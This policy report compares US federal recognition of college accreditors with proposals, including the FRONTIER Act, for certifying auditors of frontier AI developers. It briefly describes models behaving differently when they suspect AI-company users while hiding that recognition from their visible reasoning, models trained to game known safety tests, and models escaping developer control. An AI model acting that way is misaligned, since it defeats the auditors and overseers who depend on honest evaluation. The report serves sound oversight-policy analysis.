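# Federally Recognised Private Accreditors as a Model for Certifying AI Auditors, and Where the US Record Suggests It Fails

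## How the United States relies on private accreditors, and what an AI auditor would need

In American higher education, a private accreditor examines a college against the accreditor's own standards and grants or withdraws accreditation. The federal government decides which accreditors to rely on, a decision known as recognition, but does not judge the teaching itself. It pays student aid only at colleges that a recognised accreditor has approved. The federal National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) advises the Secretary of Education on which accreditors to recognise.

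Researchers and officials have proposed a related arrangement for advanced artificial intelligence. Outside auditors would examine the companies that train the most capable models (the developers), and another government-backed body would vouch for the auditors. The US federal government has recognised college accreditors since 1952, so there is a long record of what happens when a government pays out money based on private accreditors' decisions.

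### Three overseers for one college

The Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States* traces the accreditation system to the country's lack of a ministry of education. With no ministry and a great deal of autonomy, colleges vary widely in quality. Federal law also bars the Department from controlling any college's curriculum, teaching or staff.

Congress has therefore divided the oversight of colleges that want federal student aid among three parties. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2024) describes this arrangement under its official name, the "program integrity triad". The states license colleges and are responsible for consumer protection. Accreditors judge the quality of the education. The Education Department checks that a college has the finances and administration to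 handle federal money, then pays the aid. A college needs all three approvals, so one with a state licence and sound accounts still cannot join the aid programmes unless a recognised accreditor has approved it.

In the award year that ended in June 2025, students received $39 billion in Pell Grants, which go to students with financial need, and $88.1 billion in Direct Loans (Federal Student Aid, 2026). About 5,900 institutions were eligible to take part in these programmes in 2022–23.

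Accreditation is formally voluntary, and accreditors have no legal control over the colleges they examine. Their power comes from their role in deciding which colleges can receive federal student aid. A college without accreditation can lose a large part of its income, and the Congressional Research Service considers accreditation almost essential to the financial survival of some institutions, if not most. Using a private judgement to decide who gets a public benefit is usually called gatekeeping. Students can infer less from accreditation than the government's reliance on it might suggest. The Department of Education warns them that it does not oblige another college to accept their credits or an employer to accept their degree.

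A review begins with a self-study, a written report in which the college measures its performance against the accreditor's standards. A team then visits the campus to check the self-study. The team's members are mostly academics and administrators from other colleges, and they are generally unpaid. The team reports to the accreditor's decision-making commission, which can grant, renew, refuse or end accreditation, or put the college on probation. Full reviews may be as much as ten years apart, though accreditors monitor colleges in between.

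### Which accreditors hold the gate

Institutional accreditors examine a whole college, while programme accreditors examine a single department or course of study, such as a law school or an engineering degree. Federal student aid normally depends on institutional accreditation, so institutional accreditors have the main control over which colleges can receive it.

Most programme accreditors do not control access to student aid, because the college offering the programme already has its own accreditation. The exceptions mainly accredit free-standing schools that teach one subject, such as a law school outside any university. In March 2024 the Education Department recognised 37 accreditors for student aid purposes, mostly institutional accreditors but also some programme accreditors. It recognised 18 others whose approval counts only towards other federal programmes.

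Programme accreditation can still matter a good deal to students, because some states license practitioners only if their degree came from an accredited programme. Since July 2024, federal rules have required colleges in the aid system to make sure that their programmes meet such requirements. Institutional accreditation does not guarantee anything about an individual programme. Similarly, if a certifying body approved an AI audit firm as a whole, that approval would not establish that any particular audit was good.

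### From peer review to federal gate

American accreditors grew out of an effort to distinguish colleges from high schools, and were not designed to guard public money. In the late nineteenth century Americans did not agree on the difference, so groups of colleges formed voluntary associations to settle it. The associations made peer review a condition of membership and over time set up separate commissions to write and apply standards.

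The federal government began relying on existing private accreditors with a 1952 law that gave education benefits to Korean War veterans. Officials needed a way to decide which colleges could receive the money, so the Commissioner of Education began publishing a list of recognised accreditors. Congress used the same test for a student loan programme in 1958, and the Higher Education Act of 1965 extended it to student aid generally. Colleges then needed accreditation to receive a much larger pool of federal money.

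For the next 27 years the Act contained few criteria, if any, for recognising accreditors. The Department had regulations on the subject, but Congress put detailed criteria into the statute only in 1992, when the gate had been in use for forty years. Congress acted after investigators had found fraud and abuse involving for-profit schools, but it tightened the requirements for accreditors of every kind of college.

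Officials in 1952 could draw on associations with half a century of practice and a rough consensus about what a college was. A government that wanted to recognise certifiers of AI auditors today would lack both. The officials also attached money to the accreditors' verdicts well before Congress had written down what a reliable accreditor must do, and a government today could easily repeat that mistake.

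### What an AI auditor does

An AI auditor is an organisation outside the developer that checks the safety or security of the developer's models, safeguards and practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding version of the job, in which the auditor verifies particular claims, such as how much computing power a developer says it used in training, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information, which may include a model's inner workings, records of how the company makes safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

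They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the model; theft of the model or of users' data; and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They also want the auditor to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the developer's own systems even if the developer never releases it.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) classifies audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose does the checking. The paper points out that people may call a consultant hired by the company a third party, although an auditor on the company's payroll is not external oversight in a stricter sense.

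Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist in December 2025. Existing assessments were narrower. Most evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read the replies, as an ordinary customer can. The few with better access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer had considerable influence over the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results. Assessments tended to cover one model at one point in time, while developers kept changing their systems. Few evaluators looked at how a company managed risk.

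Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four assurance levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. They place the best existing work on the lowest level. One of their examples is a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The two highest levels, at which an auditor could begin to rule out deliberate deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

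The organisations that do this work include non-profits such as METR and Transluce, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and commercial firms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and that its head of AI thinks many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes vulnerable software.

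Demand for auditors has grown faster than this supply. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings. The accord created no new regulatory requirement. In early December the six companies committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of the month. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

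### Who certifies the auditor?

Six of the world's largest technology companies are hiring auditors within weeks, but AI auditors need no licence and nobody has settled who is fit to do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from strict entry rules, but the accord does omit these details, which is unsurprising given that it is only two pages long, including signatures.

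Qualified auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, or part of the work goes unexamined. Most people with that expertise work for developers or used to. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, whose staff took part in the investigation, answered that the appointment came after the work had ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. Such ties do not prove that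 anyone softened a finding, but they do mean that outsiders need a way to judge an auditor without relying on the auditor's own assurance.

They cannot easily judge by the results either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. Krywko reports that Transluce found models behave somewhat differently depending on who they think the user is, and answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the user. A college also knows when the visiting team is on campus, but the team can at least ask students and staff about the rest of the year.

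Proposals to certify AI auditors go back some years. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) that government work with others to create certifications for AI auditors and ways for regulators to recognise them. It also thought the field was too immature for compulsory audits of every high-risk system. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The government would have to approve the standards set by this "auditor of auditors". Several US bills would have governments license or approve private auditors, called independent verification organisations.

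A system for AI auditors modelled on college accreditation would have one more layer than the original. A college accreditor examines the college directly, while an accreditor of AI auditors would examine the auditor, who in turn examines the developer. The government's role would be to recognise the accreditor. The rest of this report is about whether federal recognition of private accreditors could work for certifying AI auditors, given how it has worked for colleges. The education record gives grounds for suspicion at three points.

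Accreditors have a financial reason to be lenient. They get most of their income from annual dues paid by the colleges they have approved and from fees for reviewing them, so an accreditor that expels a college loses income. An AI auditor chosen and paid by a developer has a similar incentive. Refusing developers' money, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because the auditor still depends on the developer's goodwill for access.

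Another problem is grade inflation, in which grades rise more than learning does. Accreditors may consider how many students complete their courses, and a college can raise that number by asking less of students. Similarly, a developer could train a model to do well on a known safety test, and auditors competing for clients could make their tests easier to pass.

The last is the habit of checking procedures instead of results. Suppose a developer states that its filters block requests for help with biological weapons. A process audit would check whether the company has a written policy on filtering and follows it. Outcome verification would have skilled people attack the filters and count how often they got through. Since 1992 the law has required college accreditors to have standards on student achievement, yet in a proposed rule, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), the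 Department of Education accuses many of them of approving institutions that fail on some of the most important measures of quality. In the same proposal, the department accuses some accreditors of imposing an unlawful ideology on colleges, so the charge about quality is partly political. Whether it is true depends on what accreditors have examined and what became of the students.

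## How an accreditor gains and keeps federal recognition

In August 2026, the Department of Education accused accreditors it had recognised of approving failing colleges. Before recognising an accreditor, the Department must find that it is a reliable authority on the quality of the education or training its colleges offer. The Department judges this against criteria in federal law, most of which concern the accreditor's standards and procedures. The statutory criteria set no minimum graduation or employment rate for students, and Congress has forbidden the Secretary of Education to add one.

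### What the law requires of an accreditor

Two provisions of the Higher Education Act of 1965 form the legal basis of recognition. Section 496 contains the criteria an accreditor must meet, and section 114 establishes NACIQI, the advisory committee. The Department's regulations, in Part 602 of Title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations, add detail and set out the procedure. An administration can rewrite the regulations, as the present one did in 2026, but only Congress can change the Act.

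Under section 496, an accreditor must show that it has the ability and experience to do the work. It must apply its standards consistently while respecting each college's stated mission, including a religious one. It must also inspect colleges on site at regular intervals, using reviewers trained for the task. If a college faces a penalty, the accreditor must give it written reasons and a chance to appeal. Recognition lasts no more than five years, after which the accreditor must qualify again.

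The Act also requires institutional accreditors to have standards on ten subjects:

- student achievement in relation to the college's mission, including, where appropriate, course completion, state licensing examinations and job placement rates
- curricula
- faculty
- facilities, equipment and supplies
- finances and administrative capacity, given the scale of the college's operations
- student support services
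- recruiting and admissions practices, academic calendars, catalogues, publications, grading and advertising
- the length of programmes and the objectives of the degrees or credentials
- the record of student complaints
- compliance with the rules of the student aid programmes, judged from loan default rates, audits and similar evidence

The Act lists these subjects but does not set a required level for any of them. An accreditor must have a standard on faculty, for example, but it decides how many teachers a college needs and how well qualified they should be. It can also add standards on other subjects. *The good, the bad, and the vague* (2026), an analysis by the free speech advocacy group FIRE, notes that federal regulations have historically left accreditors a great deal of freedom. Most accreditors adopted standards on free speech or academic freedom voluntarily.

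### Why the Secretary cannot set a minimum for student achievement

Section 496(g) denies the Secretary the power to establish any criteria that specify, define or prescribe the standards accreditors "shall use to assess any institution's success with respect to student achievement". Section 496(o) is broader and prohibits the Secretary from issuing regulations on the standards accreditors must have in any of the ten subjects. The list's entry on student achievement also allows different standards for different colleges and programmes, "as established by the institution", so a college helps choose the measure of its own success.

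These limits followed a dispute over federal control. In 2006 a commission appointed by Margaret Spellings, then Secretary of Education, criticised accreditation for paying too little attention to what students learned. The next year the Department tried to write regulations to push accreditors towards more specific measures of results. Colleges objected, with support from Senator Lamar Alexander, a former Secretary of Education. The Department gave up, and Congress put the prohibitions into the Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008.

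The colleges had a reasonable argument. A community college that admits almost everyone will usually graduate a smaller share of its students than a selective university, even if it teaches them well, so it could fail a single federal minimum because of whom it admits. A Secretary with the power to define achievement could also use it to influence what colleges teach.

This provision gives the government little control over the part of the accreditor's verdict that matters most to students and taxpayers. Suppose an accreditor approves a college where only one student in ten graduates. Department staff can check whether the accreditor has a standard on student achievement and whether it applied that standard to the college. They also have some room to object to a very weak standard, because the regulations require standards rigorous enough to make the accreditor a reliable authority. But they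 cannot tell the accreditor what graduation rate to demand. If Congress copied this provision into a law on AI auditors, the government could require a standard for how well a model's safeguards resist attack, but could not decide how often the safeguards may fail.

### NACIQI's 18 seats

The 2008 Act also replaced the advisory committee, whose members had all been appointed by the Secretary. NACIQI now has 18 members. The Secretary, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each appoint six. The Speaker and the president pro tempore each appoint three members on the recommendation of their chamber's majority leader and three on the recommendation of its minority leader.

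Each party's leaders in Congress therefore choose six members, whichever party controls the House or Senate, and the Secretary's appointments break the tie. If all six of the Secretary's appointees share the outlook of the president's party, that party's choices hold two-thirds of the seats. Members need not vote along party lines, and many questions before the committee have no obvious partisan answer.

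Members serve for six years. Congress staggered the first terms by giving the Secretary's appointees three years, the House's four and the Senate's six. As a result, the Secretary's six seats normally come up together, and the Secretary in office then can replace a third of the committee at once.

Section 114 requires committee members to have experience, integrity, impartiality and good judgement, along with knowledge of accreditation and the administration of higher education. Together they should represent all sectors and types of institution. They elect their own chair and must meet at least twice a year. The committee only advises the Department, which can reject its advice.

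### From application to decision

An accreditor applies for recognition in writing, with evidence that it meets each of the criteria. The application also states the scope of recognition the accreditor wants, such as the kinds of college it will accredit and the degrees they offer. Under the regulations in force until July 2027, an accreditor seeking renewal must apply two years before its current recognition expires.

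The Department then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, inviting public comment on whether the accreditor meets the criteria. Its staff compare the accreditor's documents with Part 602, section by section. They also read the public comments and any complaints against the accreditor, and they can observe its work, for instance a campus visit or a meeting where its commission makes decisions. The staff send a draft analysis to the accreditor, which can answer the criticisms and supply missing evidence before the staff complete the analysis and make a recommendation.

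NACIQI takes up the case at a public meeting. Members can question the staff and the accreditor's representatives, and they hear from outsiders who have asked to speak. They then vote on their own recommendation, which may differ from the staff's. The accreditor and the staff have about two weeks to send written comments on the committee's recommendation to the person who will decide the case.

Under the regulations, the senior Department official decides whether to recognise an accreditor. The Secretary picks this official, who must have enough seniority and knowledge of the subject to decide independently. The official normally has 90 days from the committee's meeting to decide based on the whole record, and does not have to follow the recommendation of either the staff or the committee.

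An accreditor that meets the criteria can receive recognition for up to five years. If it falls short, the Act lets the Department either limit, suspend or terminate its recognition, or give it up to 12 months to comply. The Secretary can extend that period for good cause. The accreditor usually keeps its recognition in the meantime and reports on its progress, so its approval continues to qualify colleges for student aid.

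An accreditor that disagrees with the official's decision can appeal to the Secretary. It has ten business days to give notice of the appeal and 30 days to submit it, and the decision has no effect until the Secretary has ruled. The accreditor can then go to federal court, but the Secretary's decision remains in force unless the court orders otherwise. The appeal to the Secretary offers limited independence, because the Secretary chose the official who made the original decision. The accreditor gets a judge from outside the executive branch only if it goes to court.

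The Department did not follow NACIQI's recommendation to withdraw recognition from the National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts and Sciences, which accredits cosmetology schools. *ED Restricts Membership for Cosmetology Accreditor* (Moody, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 senior officials instead prohibited the commission from adding members and put it on notice that it could face more severe penalties if it did not address a range of compliance concerns.

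The Act calls this a limit on recognition. It stopped the accreditor from growing but let it keep its existing role, so the decision did not cut off student aid to schools it had already approved. The choice is understandable, because ending recognition would have forced many schools to look for another accreditor. But it left students at those schools relying on the approval of a body that the government's own advisers had judged unfit for recognition.

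### How the rule of October 2026 came about

The Department published a new version of Part 602 on 30 October 2026 to carry out an executive order on accreditation that President Trump signed in April 2025. For regulations on student aid, the Department generally has to negotiate first with representatives of the people affected. The negotiating committee for this rule met for two week-long sessions in April and May 2026 and reached consensus on 21 May, according to the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA, 2026), an association of colleges that also reviews accreditors.

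That consensus largely settled the outcome because it bound the Department to most of the agreed text. NECHE (2026), the accreditor historically responsible for New England, told its members that the proposal published on 20 August reflected the agreement with only minor changes. The public had until 21 September to comment. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reports that the Department then made "no substantive changes", so the August proposal is a good guide to the final rule.

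The last stages of the rulemaking went quickly. *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Department answered more than 7,000 comments in just over a month. The White House budget office reviewed the rule in eight days and accepted no meetings about it. Dozens of higher education groups had asked for major revisions but did not get them.

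The administration hurried partly because of a legal deadline. The Higher Education Act requires the Department to publish student aid regulations by 1 November if they are to apply from the following 1 July, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Missing that date by a few days could have delayed the rule by a year. The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027, though the Act lets the Secretary allow earlier use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Adds Reviews of Campus Academic Freedom and Intellectual Diversity Policies* (2026) reports that accreditors can opt in from 1 January.

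### New accreditors no longer need two years of practice

Under the old regulations, an accreditor had to conduct accrediting activities for at least two years before it could seek recognition. A college that wanted to try a new accreditor had to keep its existing one to stay in the aid programmes, and so go through two sets of reviews. In a February 2026 interpretive rule in the Federal Register, the Department argued that colleges were often unwilling or unable to do both, and that the delay was a significant barrier to entry.

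The February rule kept the two-year requirement but clarified when the two years began. The U.S. Department of Education also promised to check more quickly whether a new accreditor met the basic eligibility requirements. The October rule removes the two-year requirement. A new accreditor can instead meet other criteria, such as adopting accreditation standards and operating procedures and receiving at least one application from a college or programme.

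The Commission for Public Higher Education, which six public university systems in southern states announced in 2025, could be among the first to benefit. Blake (2026), in *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution*, reports that the commission made its first accrediting decision in October 2026, when it voted to approve Florida Polytechnic University. Although the commission has existed for little more than a year, this approval already goes further than the new criterion on applications requires. It would still have to satisfy the remaining criteria and go through the staff, the committee and the senior official.

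The Act requires an accreditor to demonstrate experience as well as ability. It does not mention two years, as the Department points out in defending the change, but an organisation that has written its standards and received one application has shown very little experience or ability. It has not yet had to refuse a college that wanted its approval, or to withdraw approval from one that was failing. The Department could give newcomers short terms of recognition and examine their early decisions closely, since it will otherwise be relying on their written procedures.

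### Separation from trade associations

Some accreditors grew out of professional or trade associations and remain closely tied to them. An association can benefit from tougher entry requirements for its profession because they limit the number of competitors. Blake (2026), in *New Rule Changes the Future of Programmatic Accreditation*, found that policy experts broadly agreed that trade groups have too much influence over certain accreditors and that students spend more time and money as a result, but disagreed on whether the new rule would help.

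The Act already requires many accreditors that control access to student aid to be separate from any related association. For example, the association's leaders cannot choose the members of the accreditor's decision-making body, and the accreditor must draw up its own budget. Earlier regulations allowed the two organisations to share staff, offices and services if the accreditor paid a fair price.

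The new rule removes the exceptions for sharing resources. An accreditor must set its dues without review by the association and must not seek the association's feedback. It must disclose the relationship on its website and may not act to restrict access to jobs in the profession. The people who write its standards can no longer vote on whether individual colleges meet them.

Some of these ties will be awkward to undo. The Department of Education asked accreditors in August how long they would need to separate shared pension plans and health insurance. Separation could also be expensive for a small accreditor that has relied on a larger association for administration. The rule removes some ways for an association to apply pressure, but it cannot prevent people in the same profession from having the same interests.

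### Site visits and peer review

The rule removes what the Department calls "prescriptive site visit mandates", giving accreditors more freedom in how they carry out their reviews. But section 496 still requires accreditors that control access to student aid to conduct on-site inspections at regular intervals. The EDU Ledger's *ED Moves to Loosen Accreditor Rules* (2026) concluded that the August proposal would permit looser review models, with uncertain consequences for oversight and educational quality.

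The Act gives peer review less protection. Section 496 requires well-trained reviewers but does not require them to come from other colleges. The practice of using reviewers from other colleges comes from accreditors' own traditions and from regulations that the Department can change. Higher education groups warned that the new rule could crush existing accreditors' traditional model of peer review.

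By reducing formal requirements, the rule could let accreditors spend their time on colleges that look weak. But reviewers who know a college only through the documents it sends them would have fewer chances to notice what it left out. The result will depend on how accreditors use this freedom.

### What accreditors must now look at

The Department wants accreditors to pay more attention to student outcomes. The new rule sets expectations for how they review student achievement, in individual programmes as well as whole colleges, and directs them towards objective measures such as completion, licensing exam pass rates and economic returns.

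The limits that Congress imposed in 2008 restrict what the Department can do here. The Act already lists completion and licensing examinations, but not economic returns, as examples of what an accreditor may consider. The Department can encourage accreditors to look at all of these measures, but it cannot tell them what completion rate or level of earnings is good enough. Because it is prohibited from regulating standards in the ten subjects, even an expectation that accreditors look at these measures could be open to challenge. An accreditor could probably comply by collecting the new figures without changing its pass mark.

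The rule also covers subjects that the Act does not list. Accreditors must consider a college's policies and practices on academic freedom and intellectual diversity. Their own decisions must be neutral towards viewpoints and ideologies, with an exception for religious missions, and they may not enforce diversity requirements that the administration regards as illegal. They must also confirm that colleges comply with all federal and state laws, a much larger task than judging the quality of education.

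Nicholas Kent, the Department's chief higher education official, said that the rule would turn accreditors away from ideology and procedure and towards student success. Critics expect it to give the administration more control over colleges. They may have a legal argument against it, because section 496(g) of the Act also bars the Secretary from setting criteria for accreditors that the section does not require. The Department would have to persuade a court that intellectual diversity falls within one of the existing criteria.

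To control costs, accreditors will also have to limit the administrative burden on colleges, weigh the costs and benefits of their requirements and review the length of programmes. The rule removes the remaining geographic restrictions on which accreditor a college can use, makes it easier to change accreditor or have more than one, and states that recognition does not make accreditors immune from antitrust law.

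### Closer review of the main gatekeepers

The rule creates a review framework that focuses oversight on the main gatekeepers, the accreditors whose failures would cost taxpayers the most. Section 496 already requires the Secretary to prioritise accreditors whose colleges participate most extensively in student aid and those that attract the most complaints or legal actions.

The Secretary will recognise only accreditors whose colleges or programmes actively take part in a federal programme. NACIQI will review accreditors' applications to narrow the scope of their recognition, as well as applications to widen it. Accreditors will have to give public notice of upcoming NACIQI reviews. If the Secretary refuses to renew an accreditor's recognition, or limits or ends it early, the Department must announce this on its accreditation website.

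The Department also plans to shorten the application timetable, which it considers rigid and too long. A faster process would help new accreditors and reduce paperwork for established ones. But staff would have less time to review each application, while easier entry is likely to bring more applicants with little or no record to examine.

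## How the arrangement would carry over to AI auditors

Copying college accreditation in full would give AI auditing four levels, in which the government recognises accreditors, accreditors certify auditors, and auditors examine developers. The government could instead license auditors directly. This three-level system would have the same structure as the one for colleges, with auditors in the place of accreditors and developers in the place of colleges.

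### Four levels or three

| | Four-level design | Three-level design |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies to the government, and for what | An accreditor applies for recognition | An auditor applies for a licence |
| What the government decides | Whether the accreditor is a reliable judge of auditors | Whether the auditor is a reliable judge of developers |
| Who approves each auditor | The accreditor | The government |
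| What the status unlocks | Auditors that the accreditor has certified can carry out audits that the law requires | The auditor can carry out audits that the law requires |
| Who can withdraw it | The government can derecognise the accreditor; the accreditor can withdraw an auditor's certificate | The government can revoke the auditor's licence |

The difference matters most when an auditor does bad work. Suppose an auditor passes a developer whose filters against weapons requests do not work. With three levels, the responsible official can revoke the auditor's licence. With four, the official has to persuade the accreditor to withdraw the auditor's certificate. If the accreditor refuses, the official can act only against the accreditor, and derecognising it would disrupt every other auditor it had certified. The Department of Education faced a similar problem with the cosmetology accreditor.

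The extra level also moves officials further from the evidence. They would be reading an accreditor's files about an auditor's files about a developer.

Accreditors are useful when there are too many organisations for a government to examine. In student aid, the Department relies on roughly one accreditor for every 160 eligible institutions. Accreditors may also employ experts whom the civil service cannot attract, and they put some distance between politicians and individual verdicts. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want would be an accreditor of this kind.

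The argument from numbers is weak for frontier AI. Six companies signed the September accord. Even if each of them used several auditors, a government would probably have only a dozen or two to license. An accreditor that depended on fees from so few auditors would be short of money and find it hard to expel one. Four levels make more sense for ordinary business uses of AI, where thousands of companies might want a certificate.

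Neither design specifies what a developer gains by passing an audit. The government pays AI developers no subsidy comparable to student aid, so a law would have to make some other benefit depend on passing, such as permission to release a model, protection from lawsuits or access to government contracts. Otherwise, a developer that fails an audit faces consequences only if customers, courts or regulators choose to act on the result.

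### The FRONTIER Act

The closest US text to the three-level design is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft the two had released seven weeks earlier.

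The bill is not law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Trahan has since revised it. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted the revised version as one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

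In the July text, that regulator is an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on bigger developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

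### An unlicensed auditor for compliance

Every large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Once a year it would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed them.

The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the framework, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It would have to disclose its methods, the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The developer would have to give the auditor the records, systems and staff access it reasonably needs, but could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

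This auditor does not need a licence, but the bill requires it to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The bill also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. No official checks the auditor's competence beforehand, so the developer in effect decides who is qualified by choosing whom to hire. Desai found the same gap in the voluntary accord, and the bill closes it only for the largest companies.

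### A licensed auditor for adequacy

A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, and whether the developer follows its own rules. Its work would cover models the developer uses only internally.

The bill defines protection as good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

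This definition requires an auditor to weigh a filter's measured failure rate against the value of, say, faster drug discovery, which is closer to a political judgement than a technical one. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. A developer could also argue that a very useful model should pass with weaker safeguards. The Under Secretary could reduce disagreement by setting minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill instructs the office to do.

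The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months, far more often than accreditors fully review colleges. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one. A senior IVO member must sign to certify that the report is accurate and that the IVO has no conflict of interest.

Suppose the developer receives a report on 1 March that identifies a weakness. By 15 March it must tell the IVO what it has done or will do about it. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate, and the developer must send the government a summary, including that opinion, by 31 March. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. It has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

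These deadlines suit a product that changes every few months. But the duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. This avoids forcing companies to hire auditors that do not exist. It also means the duty never begins if nobody qualifies, and a single small IVO with room for one client would start the one-year wait for every very large developer.

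### How an auditor would gain a licence

An applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must describe the tests and methods the applicant will use, how it will keep them up to date as models change, and how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them. The plan must also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection.

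Like a college accreditor, an IVO would submit its own methods for government approval, but the government's powers would be very different. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for both developers' frameworks and IVOs' assessments, and could refuse a licence because a proposed test was too weak. The bill therefore has no equivalent of the ban on federal standards for student achievement, the restriction that most weakens recognition in education.

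Expert panels, each dealing with one or more catastrophic risks, would advise the Under Secretary on issuing and revoking licences. They are the bill's closest counterpart to NACIQI, with the clear advantage that they can specialise. NACIQI considers every type of accreditor, whereas a panel on biological weapons could consist of experts on those weapons.

NACIQI has a much firmer legal basis than the panels would, because Congress wrote its membership and terms into the Higher Education Act. The bill leaves the formation of the panels to regulations written by the Under Secretary, who could therefore have a large say in choosing his or her own advisers. The bill does not guarantee public meetings like NACIQI's, and some of the panels' work would involve information too sensitive to discuss in public.

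Trahan knew the education model before she wrote the FRONTIER Act, having earlier introduced an Accreditation Reform Act. The think tank Third Way, in a statement carried by Career Education Review, praised that earlier bill for giving NACIQI a larger role in reviewing accreditors and for bringing outcome data into federal recognition. The FRONTIER Act does not mention NACIQI or colleges, and its resemblance to the education model may simply reflect that both deal with private examiners whom the government has to vet.

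### How an auditor would lose its licence

The bill obliges the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified do not reach, or have not reached, acceptable levels of protection
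- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill's section on verification

The fourth ground holds the IVO responsible for results, but an IVO can keep its licence if it found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer failed to act. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to record the problems it finds. The ground concerning obsolete methods has no obvious equivalent in education law, but AI auditing needs such a rule because a test that was hard last year may now be useless.

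It is hard to tell whether a verified model was unsafe, because catastrophes are rare and an IVO with poor methods could go years without one. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but the bill does not require a fixed number of these back-checks or require a different IVO to do them. Without them, the Under Secretary would rarely have grounds to revoke a licence for bad results.

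Unlike education law, which limits how long recognition lasts, the bill also puts no expiry date on licences. The Under Secretary could add one by regulation, which would force the office to review even IVOs that had drawn no complaints.

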